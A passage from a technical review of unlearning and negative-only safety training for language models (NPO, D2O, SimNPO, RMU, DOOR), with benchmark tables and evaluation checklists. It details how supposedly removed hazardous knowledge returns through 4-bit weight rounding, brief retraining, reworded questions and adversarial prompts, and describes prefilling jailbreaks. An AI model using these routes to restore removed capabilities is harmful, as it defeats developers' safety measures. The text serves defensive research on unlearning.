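Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing also limits on-policy training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2025 every 100 steps, with 128 tries per problem. The share of problems solved did not rise steadily, whether they trained on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. They attribute this to probability concentrating on answers the model already favoured. However, GRPO also raises the probability of correct solutions, and Zhu and colleagues found that this alone reduces variety. The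 result therefore does not show how much lowering the probability of wrong answers contributed.

To counter the concentration, Huo and colleagues alternate GRPO with training on solutions sampled from the model, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within 128 tries by 10 percentage points, to 63.3%, on one mathematics benchmark. When the aim is to remove harmful answers, this step could make them more likely again unless the samples are filtered.

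Zhu and colleagues matched PPO and GRPO on mathematics, but they had a checker that labelled every sample, and wrong answers from the current model at every stage. Their result is therefore weak evidence about training on a fixed file of bad answers. When a harmful model is trained away from its first-choice answer, the answer it gives instead may be just as harmful.

### Measuring where the probability went

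The training loss cannot reveal squeezing, because it measures only the bad answers, or in D2O the gap between them and the anchors. A developer can adapt Ren and Sutherland's method by saving the starting model's answers to about 100 ordinary prompts, along with several rewordings of the bad answers. These should stay out of the training data. Every 50 steps or so, the developer then records:

- the log-probability of the bad answers, their rewordings and the saved answers, each as a separate curve;
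- the sum of the top token's log-probability at every position of the saved answers;
- a few dozen new samples, to read rather than score.

In a healthy run, the log-probabilities of the bad answers and their rewordings fall while those of the saved answers barely change. If the saved answers' log-probability falls and the top tokens' rises, the model is squeezing probability onto the top tokens. If both fall, the model is probably spreading probability over many tokens, and its samples are likely to look random rather than repetitive. A rise in the top tokens' log-probability is harmless if the saved answers' log-probability also rises, which may happen when a retain loss makes the model more confident in good text.

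Reworded answers need their own likelihood curve because training affects them less than it affects the exact text. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the likelihood of the rejected answers fell faster than that of ChatGPT's rewordings of them. A developer who tracks only the training text will overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

The table lists five common symptoms with their most plausible causes and remedies, which may not apply to every run. The last column distinguishes documented cases from inferences.

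| Symptom | Likely cause | What to measure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens or gibberish | The push does not fade, or many improbable negatives squeeze the output onto a few tokens | Top-token probability on ordinary prompts; repeated phrases in samples | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then raise β or lower the learning rate; use the model's own bad answers | Documented for gradient ascent by Yao and colleagues, and for DPO by Ren |
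| "I don't know" to ordinary questions | The loss rewards a stock reply, or that reply was already the likeliest alternative | Share of stock replies to ordinary questions before and after training | Remove the stock reply from the loss; add ordinary questions with real answers to the retain set | Documented for training on the stock reply by Zhang and colleagues; squeezing into it is an inference |
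| Unwanted content survives in paraphrase | The bad examples cover too few wordings or types of question | Log-probability of reworded answers; accuracy on reworded and reversed questions | Add those wordings and questions to the forget set; sample and label new answers | Documented for NPO by Peleg and colleagues |
| Some examples untouched, others over-suppressed | Memorised and barely known answers start with equal weights, or lengths vary widely | Log-probability per token of each answer, compared with similar text the model never saw | Use SimNPO, or a reference model from before training on the data | Documented for NPO by Fan and colleagues |
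| Falling anchor or retain probability | Shared weights spread the push, or squeezing favours other answers | Log-ratios of anchors and held-out retain answers, separately from the loss | Add a loss on the anchors; raise the retain weight | Documented for DPO's preferred answers by Ren and Sutherland; for D2O's anchors, an inference |

Fixing one symptom can cause another. For example, adding paraphrases to the forget set increases the number of updates, which can lower the probability of retained answers. A developer should change one setting at a time and repeat all the measurements, including those that looked fine before.

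## Judging the result in unlearning

An unlearned model should behave like one that was never trained on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues adopt this goal for NPO and distinguish it from the weaker goal of only stopping unwanted answers. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about a forgotten author meets only the weaker goal, because a model that had never read about the author would probably give a fluent wrong answer in its usual style.

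Under the stricter goal, a model can also forget too much. MUSE, the benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, uses questions about the forgotten text and scores the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama-2-7B model trained only on the articles to keep. It still scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about the articles to forget, so an unlearned model that scores zero has forgotten much more than it should.

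### NPO's results on TOFU in 2024

Zhang and colleagues, who designed NPO, compared three versions of it with nine baselines: three forms of gradient ascent, three of DPO, two of KTO, and training on "I don't know". They started every run from Llama-2-7B-chat, trained for ten epochs, and averaged the reported scores over five random seeds.

- **1% of the authors:** All three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality. Some baselines also passed the 0.05 threshold.
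- **5%:** Only the NPO versions passed.
- **10%:** Every baseline failed. Only NPO with a retain loss combined a pass with well-preserved model utility.
- **20% and 30%:** Only NPO with a retain loss passed.
- **50% and 90%:** NPO passed once the experimenters had raised the weight of the retain loss.

This was a large advance, because other methods at the time already performed poorly at 10%. But the plots show each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which affects the comparison.

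Plotting each method's peak helps gradient ascent most, because its forget quality peaks only briefly, whereas NPO's rises to a plateau. A developer who stopped at a fixed epoch would probably see a wider gap between the two methods than the plots show. Plotting the peak also makes every method's score optimistic, because a developer without a retain model cannot find the peak.

Forget quality is a p-value, and its average over five seeds does not show how many runs passed. If four runs score zero and the fifth scores 0.30, the average is 0.06, which counts as a pass even though only one run passed.

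Later results for NPO on the 10% task vary. The SimNPO paper reports a passing forget quality of 0.29, while *OFMU* (2025) reports that NPO degraded sharply on both Llama-2-7B-chat and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Both papers promote rival methods, and NPO's scores depend heavily on tuning.

### OpenUnlearning: eight methods under the same rules

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a common code base for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and used it to rank eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. Each method got 27 tuning trials. The ranking combines three scores by their harmonic mean:

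- **Forgetting** is high when the model shows little knowledge of the forget set on four measures, including extraction strength.
- **Privacy** comes from membership tests, which try to tell whether a model trained on a given text. It is high when those tests give the same results on the unlearned model as on the retain model.
- **Utility** combines model utility with a check for gibberish, relative to the model before unlearning.

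One of the eight, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations on forget text towards a random direction and keeps those on retain text close to their original values. The mean in the table's last column excludes privacy.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
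| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL (imitates its own outputs with the forget token's logit lowered) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO (DPO with invented alternative facts) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
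| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| *Retain model* | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

NPO ties for fourth overall, far behind SimNPO and RMU. Without the privacy score, NPO is still fourth but ranks ahead of both, and gradient ascent moves from last to first.

The ranking that includes privacy is more trustworthy because the one without it rewards excessive forgetting. Without privacy, the harmonic mean of the retain model, which never saw the data to be forgotten, works out to 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods. (The paper's table instead repeats 0.58, the three-part figure that includes privacy.) NPO's forgetting score of 0.52 is well above the retain model's 0.31, while SimNPO's is almost identical to the retain model's.

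The selection rule may explain part of NPO's low privacy score. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer doesn't have the retain model needed to compute privacy. This rule favours settings that forget too much. NPO might rank higher with a gentler setting, but a developer would have no obvious way to find it. The ranking is also not fully independent, because Mekala and Dorna helped design AltPO.

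### MUSE and WMDP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran NPO and gradient ascent on both halves of MUSE, using Llama-2-7B for the news and ICLM-7B for the books. "Verbatim" measures how closely the model's continuation of a forgotten passage matches the original wording. The two knowledge columns show how well the model answers questions about the forgotten text and the retained text.

| Model | News: verbatim | News: forgotten | News: retained | Books: verbatim | Books: forgotten | Books: retained |
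|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 44.2 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.3 | 46.1 | 38.6 | 0.4 | 13.4 | 58.6 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 16.6 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 35.1 |

With a retain loss, NPO kept more useful knowledge than gradient ascent on both halves, but on the news half it still scored 16 points below the retrained model. It also forgot unevenly. It almost never continued a news article word for word, less often than the retrained model would by chance, but it had more knowledge of the articles' content than the retrained model did.

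NPO with a KL penalty looks closest to the retrained model on the news articles it was meant to forget. However, MUSE also includes a membership test, where a score of zero matches the retrained model. The original model scores −99.8 and the NPO model −94.0, so an outsider could still tell that the NPO model had trained on the articles.

WMDP covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it has no retrained model to compare against. Fan and colleagues, who designed SimNPO, tested three unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B-beta. Accuracy on the biology questions was 32% after RMU and 26% after either NPO or SimNPO. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 57% after RMU, 44% after NPO and 48% after SimNPO. Guessing scores 25% on these four-option questions, so NPO and SimNPO removed nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge the test can detect, but they left less general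 knowledge than RMU did. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's better retention to its changing only three layers.

That damage is partly avoidable. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, NPO with a corrected gradient direction scored 30% on biology and 56% on MMLU, close to RMU's results. NPO no longer leads on any of these benchmarks, but it remains a strong baseline, and the changes that improve it mostly keep its basic idea.

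### Does the knowledge come back?

All the scores so far are measured right after unlearning. They cannot distinguish knowledge the model has lost from knowledge it retains but does not express. Researchers test for retained knowledge by changing the model slightly and measuring again.

Brief retraining can restore knowledge that unlearning appeared to remove. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used NPO with a retain loss to unlearn WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B-beta, then trained the model for one epoch on a few forget examples. Accuracy rose from 26% to 43% after 20 examples, 61% after 40 and 63% after 60, which is close to the original model's accuracy. Sixty examples are unlikely to contain the answers to the whole test, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

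On MUSE, the same researchers found that word-for-word recall changed more after retraining than knowledge of the content did.

**Rounding.** On the news text, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the verbatim score of NPO with a retain loss from 0.3 to 33.2. The original model scores 34.2 after the same rounding, so rounding undid nearly all of the unlearning. On the books, the score rose from 0.4 to 66.0. Across the unlearning methods with a retain loss or KL penalty, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, and two 4-bit techniques more sophisticated than simple rounding did no better.

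They explain this by the size of the weight changes. At 4 bits, the gap between neighbouring levels is one eighth of the largest weight in a block, 16 times the gap at 8 bits. A weight rounds to the same value as before unless unlearning moves it across a boundary between levels. If the change is a hundredth of a gap, only about one weight in a hundred crosses. Unlearning usually changes weights only slightly, because developers use low learning rates and a retain loss to protect other abilities.

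The results for NPO without a retain term fit this explanation. At full precision, the NPO model scored zero on both forgotten and retained news. After rounding to 4 bits, it scored 25.4 on forgotten news and 27.9 on retained news, while the model that had collapsed under gradient ascent stayed at zero. NPO had apparently changed the weights much less, as its slower divergence would suggest, so rounding could undo more of the change.

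Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weights where it happens to forget, and any disturbance can push it out. When they plotted the two losses around an unlearned model, the forget loss changed much more sharply than the retain loss. Such a narrow region would also explain why brief retraining is enough to undo the unlearning.

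Rounding an unlearned model's weights doesn't always bring back what it was trained to forget. Dorna and colleagues rounded their unlearned TOFU models to 4 bits and saw little rise in word overlap with the forgotten answers, even though they chose models trained at a low learning rate. They used a smaller model, a different task and another number format, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

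Earlier work cited by Dorna and colleagues found that rewording the questions raised an unlearned model's score as much as tenfold. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives examples from NPO on TOFU. When asked about one invented author, the unlearned model gave an answer that shared little wording with the correct one (an overlap of 0.25) but still traced the sustainability themes in his work to Taipei, as the correct answer did. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. Peleg and colleagues provide better evidence of that. After NPO on a narrow forget set, they could still elicit 96% of the facts with at least one question per fact.

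Fan, Jia and colleagues also tried adversarial prompts and found that NPO lost much of its effect. NPO had barely changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, so a prompt that gets the model past its opening words can elicit knowledge that training had not removed.

**Recognising an unlearned model.** *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that a classifier can identify a model unlearned with NPO from its outputs more than 97% of the time. On prompts about the forgotten subject, NPO models put almost all their probability on a single token, much as the squeezing effect predicts. Even when trained only on answers to general knowledge questions, the classifier exceeded 99% accuracy on answers to hazardous questions about the forgotten subject. The experiment cannot show how recognisable a properly retrained model would be, but such a model is unlikely to be so certain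 of its next token on a subject it should know nothing about.

### Making NPO harder to undo

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Fan, Jia and colleagues apply it to the forget term only:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

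Here δ is a change to the weights, standing in for an attacker's retraining, and ρ limits its size. At each step, the program computes the forget gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss most, computes the gradient again there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights. For small ρ, the forget term is approximately

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)\rVert$$

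so SAM in effect penalises a steep forget loss.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, where lower is better, after retraining on forget examples. Besides SAM, it includes two related techniques: adding random noise to the weights during training, and averaging the weights over several checkpoints.

| Method | MMLU | Before retraining | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three epochs |
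|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with random noise | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

After one epoch of retraining, SAM's advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points with 20 examples to 8 with 60. It was largest, at 22 points, after three epochs on the same 20 examples. With 60 examples, accuracy still recovered to 55%, so SAM makes recovery harder but does not prevent it. SAM also resisted retraining better when the data was unrelated to biology, and adversarial prompts did not bring back the forgotten knowledge.

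SAM lowered MMLU by two points and requires a second gradient on the forget data at every step. The distance ρ also needs tuning. SAM barely helped at 0.001 and interfered with forgetting at 0.1. Fan, Jia and colleagues used 0.01.

A flatter loss may not explain the improvement. For a single answer, the length of NPO's gradient is the gradient weight W times the length of ∇log π(y|x). Training can reduce this length by finding a flatter region or by making the answer less likely, which shrinks W. The matching accuracies before retraining do not rule out the second possibility, since 26% is close to chance and could not fall much further. Comparing the models at equal log-ratios would settle the question.

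RMU kept more general knowledge than any version of NPO tested here, scoring 57% on MMLU, but was less resistant to retraining than NPO with SAM. Fan, Jia and colleagues suggest that RMU is vulnerable because it changes only three layers, while retraining can change all of them.

Two defences target rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raise the learning rate at least fivefold and update only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. When they applied this to NPO with a retain loss on the books dataset, the verbatim score stayed at zero after rounding to 4 bits, but the retained knowledge score at full precision fell from 57.0 to 46.1. They describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings.

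During training, Wang, Deng and colleagues simulate rounding on the weights that matter most to forgetting, and they update only selected layers. The table compares the two defences on MUSE news, with every model rounded to 4 bits.

| Model at 4 bits | Verbatim | Forgotten knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| NPO, retain loss | 33.2 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
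| With large, selective updates | 21.1 | 35.9 | 32.0 |
| With simulated rounding | 21.8 | 34.3 | 37.2 |

Both defences bring the two forgetting scores close to the retrained model's, but the better one loses 11 points of retained knowledge. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes a third approach, unlearning through low-rank adapters instead of updating all the weights.

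### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a *trace*, before its final answer, so unlearning has to cover both. *REDaCT* (2026) defines success as removing the forget set's influence from the trace and the answer while preserving performance on the retain set.

A model that has unlearned an answer may still reveal sensitive information in its reasoning trace. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the traces still revealed such information in 19.7% of the WMDP samples. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning was not a reliable fix, because although this can suppress traces in mathematics and programming, it worked less well in subjects like biology, where questions often need little reasoning.

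That figure is for RMU, and NPO's could be higher or lower. NPO's formula suggests two difficulties. If the loss covers only the final answer, it does not directly train the model to change the trace. If it covers the trace and answer as one sequence, the trace dominates the log-ratio. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight on a trace of 1,000 tokens halves after the trace's log-probability falls by an average of just 0.011 nats per token. Most of those tokens are also ordinary reasoning words that the model must still use elsewhere. A developer would probably have to use a much smaller β, or apply the loss only to the passages that contain the facts to be forgotten.

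Measuring leakage in traces is harder than scoring answers. *CiPO* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for reasoning models, has another language model read each trace and rate from 0 to 1 how much the trace retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten fact. But a trace can mention the right answer as one guess among several, even if the model never learned it. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) accepts that earlier work established leakage but warns that measurements of it can be confounded. Running the same judge on traces from a model that never saw the forget set would show how many apparent leaks are guesses.

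### Which metrics reward suppression

*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", sorts the benchmarks by whether they compare a model with a retrained one. TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's membership test do. MUSE's verbatim and knowledge scores, which measure overlap, treat lower as better and make no such comparison. WMDP measures only whether the model has lost a capability. A model that produces gibberish about the forgotten subject gets a perfect result on those two MUSE scores and a near-perfect one on WMDP. Gibberish also scores well on extraction strength.

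Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one detects excessive forgetting, but it doesn't reveal knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. On MUSE news, NPO with a retain loss scored +107.2 on the membership test, meaning that the model showed even less sign of having been trained on the forgotten articles than the retrained model did. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits changed the score to −99.8, the same as before unlearning.

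Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics. They trained 30 models with the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and 30 without, then scored how well each metric distinguished the two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. They also checked whether a metric's assessment of roughly 400 unlearned models still held after rounding the weights to 4 bits and after one epoch of retraining on the forget set. A model's retraining score is 0.5 if its knowledge score rose twice as much as the retain model's.

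| Metric | Tells models apart | Survives rounding | Survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, separates the two groups best but is among the least reliable metrics after retraining. Word overlap separates them worst of these metrics but is still common. Wang, Deng and colleagues, for example, use it to judge forgetting on TOFU. Extraction strength did best overall, but a developer should pair it with a metric that penalises excessive forgetting.

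### Checks before calling a model unlearned

1. **Build a comparison model.** If the unwanted data entered during fine-tuning, repeat the fine-tuning without it, on a smaller model if necessary. If that is impossible, as with most knowledge from pretraining, the developer can claim suppression but has no evidence of equivalence to retraining.
2. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** Choose the epoch and settings without consulting the comparison model, run at least three seeds, and report each one separately.
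3. **Vary the questions.** Ask about each fact directly, reworded and in reverse, sample several answers, and count the fact as remembered if any of them reveals it. For a reasoning model, read the traces as well.
4. **Measure what should remain.** Test close neighbours of the forgotten subject separately from general ability, and look for gibberish on forget prompts.
5. **Test the model that users will get.** Repeat every measurement after rounding the weights to the precision used in deployment, and compare the result with the original and comparison models after the same rounding.
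6. **Retrain briefly.** Train on a small part of the forget set and test on the rest. Do the same to the comparison model, since some improvement is ordinary learning.

The last two checks matter most when other people will have the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can round its weights or retrain it. If users can reach the model only through an interface, the developer controls both rounding and retraining, and a model that fails only the retraining check may be acceptable for blocking harmful answers. It would still not satisfy a legal duty to delete someone's data if that duty requires removing the information from the weights.

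## Judging the result in safety alignment

Safety training has no equivalent of TOFU's retain model, because nobody can build a reference model that answers every harmful request as it should. Researchers instead score the trained model's answers with classifiers, other language models or human raters. A model that writes only gibberish or refuses every request never gives harmful instructions, so a harmfulness score means little without tests of general ability and of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python program.

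### D2O's results on Alpaca-7B

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on another 1,582. Besides MMLU, the test of general knowledge, they report three main scores:

- **Harmfulness** comes from a model trained on the dataset's own safety labels. Lower is safer.
- **Helpfulness** comes from a similar model, trained on labels for which answer people found better.
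- **Win rate** is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 rated the answer above the original Alpaca's. The instructions to GPT-4 put harmlessness first.

| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no safety training | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 | 38.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human-preferred answers | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.1 | 33.2 |
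| Fine-tuning on D2O's anchors | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO, 14,016 human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| DPO, pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | −0.73 | −10.43 | 45.5 | 38.8 |
| DPO, anchors as the preferred answers | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 | 38.6 |
| DPO, 297,394 human-labelled pairs | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2 | 37.8 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 | 38.7 |

D2O had the lowest harmfulness and the highest win rate, with no loss on MMLU. It also beat DPO trained on 21 times as many pairs. Its helpfulness score fell by 1.31, about as much as DPO's. Some of this drop is probably unavoidable, because many test prompts ask for something harmful and a refusal counts as unhelpful. The examples suggest that D2O sometimes offers a harmless alternative when it refuses. When asked what would be easy to steal from a big store, Alpaca and a DPO model listed goods, while the D2O model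 suggested borrowing or renting.

The scores have weaknesses. The harmfulness model was trained on the same dataset as the models it scores, and its accuracy on held-out data is only 70%. Of two broader reward models, one ranks D2O first and the other ranks it slightly behind two versions of DPO. The win rate also doesn't count ties as wins. For one weak variant of D2O, GPT-4 rated 22% of the answers better than Alpaca's and 80% better or equal, so about 58% were ties. DPO's win rate of 32% therefore doesn't mean that it made Alpaca worse.

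In a human evaluation, two students rated answers to 200 test prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated D2O more harmless than both Alpaca and a DPO model trained on the full dataset, and about as helpful as the DPO model. The students' ratings agreed closely, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge that there were only two raters and that they had similar backgrounds.

Results on other models depended on how much room they had to improve. Qwen2-1.5B's harmfulness score fell from 5.61 to −3.81, compared with 4.30 for DPO. Phi-3-mini, which had already had preference training, changed little, from −14.93 to −15.13.

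The number of anchors, K, mattered most for helpfulness. With a single anchor, D2O was already less harmful than DPO on the 14,016 pairs, but its helpfulness was poor. Both scores were best at nine anchors, although the main run used 11. The published α and β of 0.1 are a compromise, because halving β lowered harmfulness to −6.22 but also lowered the answers' scores on a general reward model.

### How bad are the preferred answers?

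Duan and colleagues consider the human-preferred answers too noisy to train on, so they discard them. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators marked both answers as unsafe in 47% of the pairs. On those pairs, DPO trains the model to make one unsafe answer more likely than the other. GPT-4's judgments matched the human preference in only 48% of the pairs it judged, although some of the rest may be ties.

They also ran a toxicity classifier on the preferred answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH, another preference dataset. It flagged 8% in one and 34% in the other, but their table and discussion assign these figures to opposite datasets. Both figures are well below the 47% or more of PKU-SafeRLHF's preferred answers that annotators marked as unsafe, so the classifier's threshold for flagging an answer differs from the annotators' standard.

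The training results are better evidence. Replacing the human-preferred answers with D2O's anchors, while keeping DPO and the same bad answers, lowered harmfulness from −1.02 to −2.97, although there were also 11 times as many anchors as human-preferred answers, which may have helped. Fine-tuning Phi-3-mini, which was already fairly safe, on the human-preferred answers raised its harmfulness from −14.93 to 0.96.

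That argument applies to this dataset's preferred answers, and better ones help. When Duan and colleagues added good answers checked by GPT-4o to D2O's anchors on Phi-3-mini, helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78 and harmfulness fell slightly. A developer can also filter the pairs instead of discarding every preferred answer. SafeDPO, a baseline in *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe and swaps the labels if only the preferred answer is unsafe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, that would keep about half of the pairs.

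### Is D2O really negative-only?

The ablations show where D2O's improvement comes from. The table combines them with two rows from the main results.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Anchors only, by fine-tuning | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7 |
| Bad answers only (NPO's formula) | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
| Bad answers and anchors sampled without safety instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |
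| Bad answers and anchors, no resampling | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8 |
| Bad answers and anchors (full D2O) | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |

Training on bad answers alone lowered harmfulness by 2.27 points, and training on anchors alone lowered it by 2.80. D2O, which combines the two, lowered it by 5.63, slightly more than their sum. Alpaca generated the anchors under instructions to be harmless, so roughly half of the improvement seems to come from examples of good behaviour.

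Without the safety instructions, D2O improved the harmfulness score by only 0.27 points, 95% less than with them. This was less effective than using no anchors at all, probably because the harmful anchors cancelled most of the push against the bad answers. Helpfulness fell less in that run, but this seems to be mainly because the model changed less.

So D2O uses only negative human labels, although its training signal is not purely negative. Duan and colleagues list the dependence on instructions as a limitation. It may be a small one in practice, because writing 11 instructions takes much less work than writing or checking 14,016 good answers. But the method needs a model that already behaves acceptably when told to, and a very small or poorly instructed model may not.

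*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) cites D2O as evidence for a general theory but doesn't mention the instructions. Cheng argues that preferences depend on context and can never be fully specified, whereas prohibitions are discrete and checkable. As prohibitions accumulate, they should narrow the possible answers until only acceptable ones remain. D2O's ablation is poor support for this, since the version without positive guidance hardly improved. The theory also assumes that a new prohibition never brings back an answer that an earlier one excluded. Training on examples doesn't guarantee this, because the probability taken from one bad answer can go to another. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive signals.

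Resampling the anchors during training made almost no difference. Harmfulness fell by 4.9 points in the first quarter of the run, or about 110 updates. The policy generates no new anchors until update 200, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement came before any resampling.

The benefit of averaging the anchors inside the sigmoid is harder to judge. D2O scored −4.27 against −2.97 for DPO on the same data, which favours averaging. A variant that averages the separate DPO losses scored −3.39. But Duan and colleagues report identical harmfulness, helpfulness and general reward for an unrelated variant that updates both reference models, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

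### Does NPO cause collapse or prevent it?

Zhang and colleagues present NPO as the solution to catastrophic collapse, but Duan and colleagues warn that the same loss, apart from the factor of 2/β, leads to "catastrophic unlearning". These claims contradict each other if both groups are describing the same failure.

The ablation doesn't show a collapse. A model trained with NPO's formula on bad answers alone scored −0.91 on harmfulness, −13.49 on helpfulness and 34.3% on win rate. DPO, which also had a human-preferred answer for every prompt, scored −1.02, −13.39 and 32.4%. Dropping the preferred answers made almost no difference to these scores. Duan and colleagues give no MMLU score for this run, so the model could have lost general knowledge, but a model that produced gibberish would be unlikely to match DPO on the other three scores.

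They use the term loosely, since they also apply it to their gradient ascent baseline, whose harmfulness and helpfulness scores are both within 0.15 of the original Alpaca's and whose MMLU score is unchanged. That model had barely learned anything, perhaps because its training included an opposing gradient on truthful answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, gradient ascent did reduce a model's output to fragments and whitespace.

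The two papers also compare NPO with different alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compare it with gradient ascent, and their best results on larger forget sets need a retain loss. Duan and colleagues compare it with a method that learns from 154,176 examples of instructed behaviour, and they use NPO's formula without retain data. The tasks also differ, because a fluent wrong answer about a fictitious author is a success on TOFU, whereas a fluent answer to a request for malware may still be harmful. The results are consistent with NPO avoiding the collapse of gradient ascent without teaching the model how to reply to a harmful request.

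Neither paper contains a fair comparison of D2O and NPO. Zhang and colleagues' baselines do not include D2O, and the ablation puts NPO at a disadvantage. The β used for NPO may also have been too high. For DPO, harmfulness fell from 0.50 at β = 0.5 to 0.06 at 0.3 and −1.02 at 0.1, the lowest value tried, and results with NPO's formula might also have improved below 0.1. A fair test would tune β for both methods and give NPO a retain loss on the same anchors, then repeat the comparison with no safety instructions for either method.

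### Adding refusals back to NPO

Two of NPO's designers also worked on a later safety method that combines NPO with good answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, call it DOOR. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y_s\,|\,x,\,y_{h,<k})\right] + L_{\text{NPO}}(y_h)$$

where y_s is a refusal, y_h is a harmful answer and y_{h,<k} is the beginning of that harmful answer, cut off at a random point. The first term trains the model to refuse even after it has started to comply. This targets *prefilling*, a jailbreak (an attack that gets a model past its safety training) in which the attacker writes the opening words of the answer and lets the model continue.

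To get enough harmful answers, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to be harmful and collect its answers to harmful prompts. They also add a retain loss on ordinary instructions.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues separate the term that trains the refusal from the term that pushes down the harmful answer, because DPO's training signal for the refusal fades too early. If β = 0.1 and the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats while the refusal is no more likely than at the start, DPO's weight factor is σ(−5) = 0.0067, about 1% of its starting value. Training on the pair nearly stops, although the model hasn't learned to refuse. In DOOR, only the push against the harmful answer fades.

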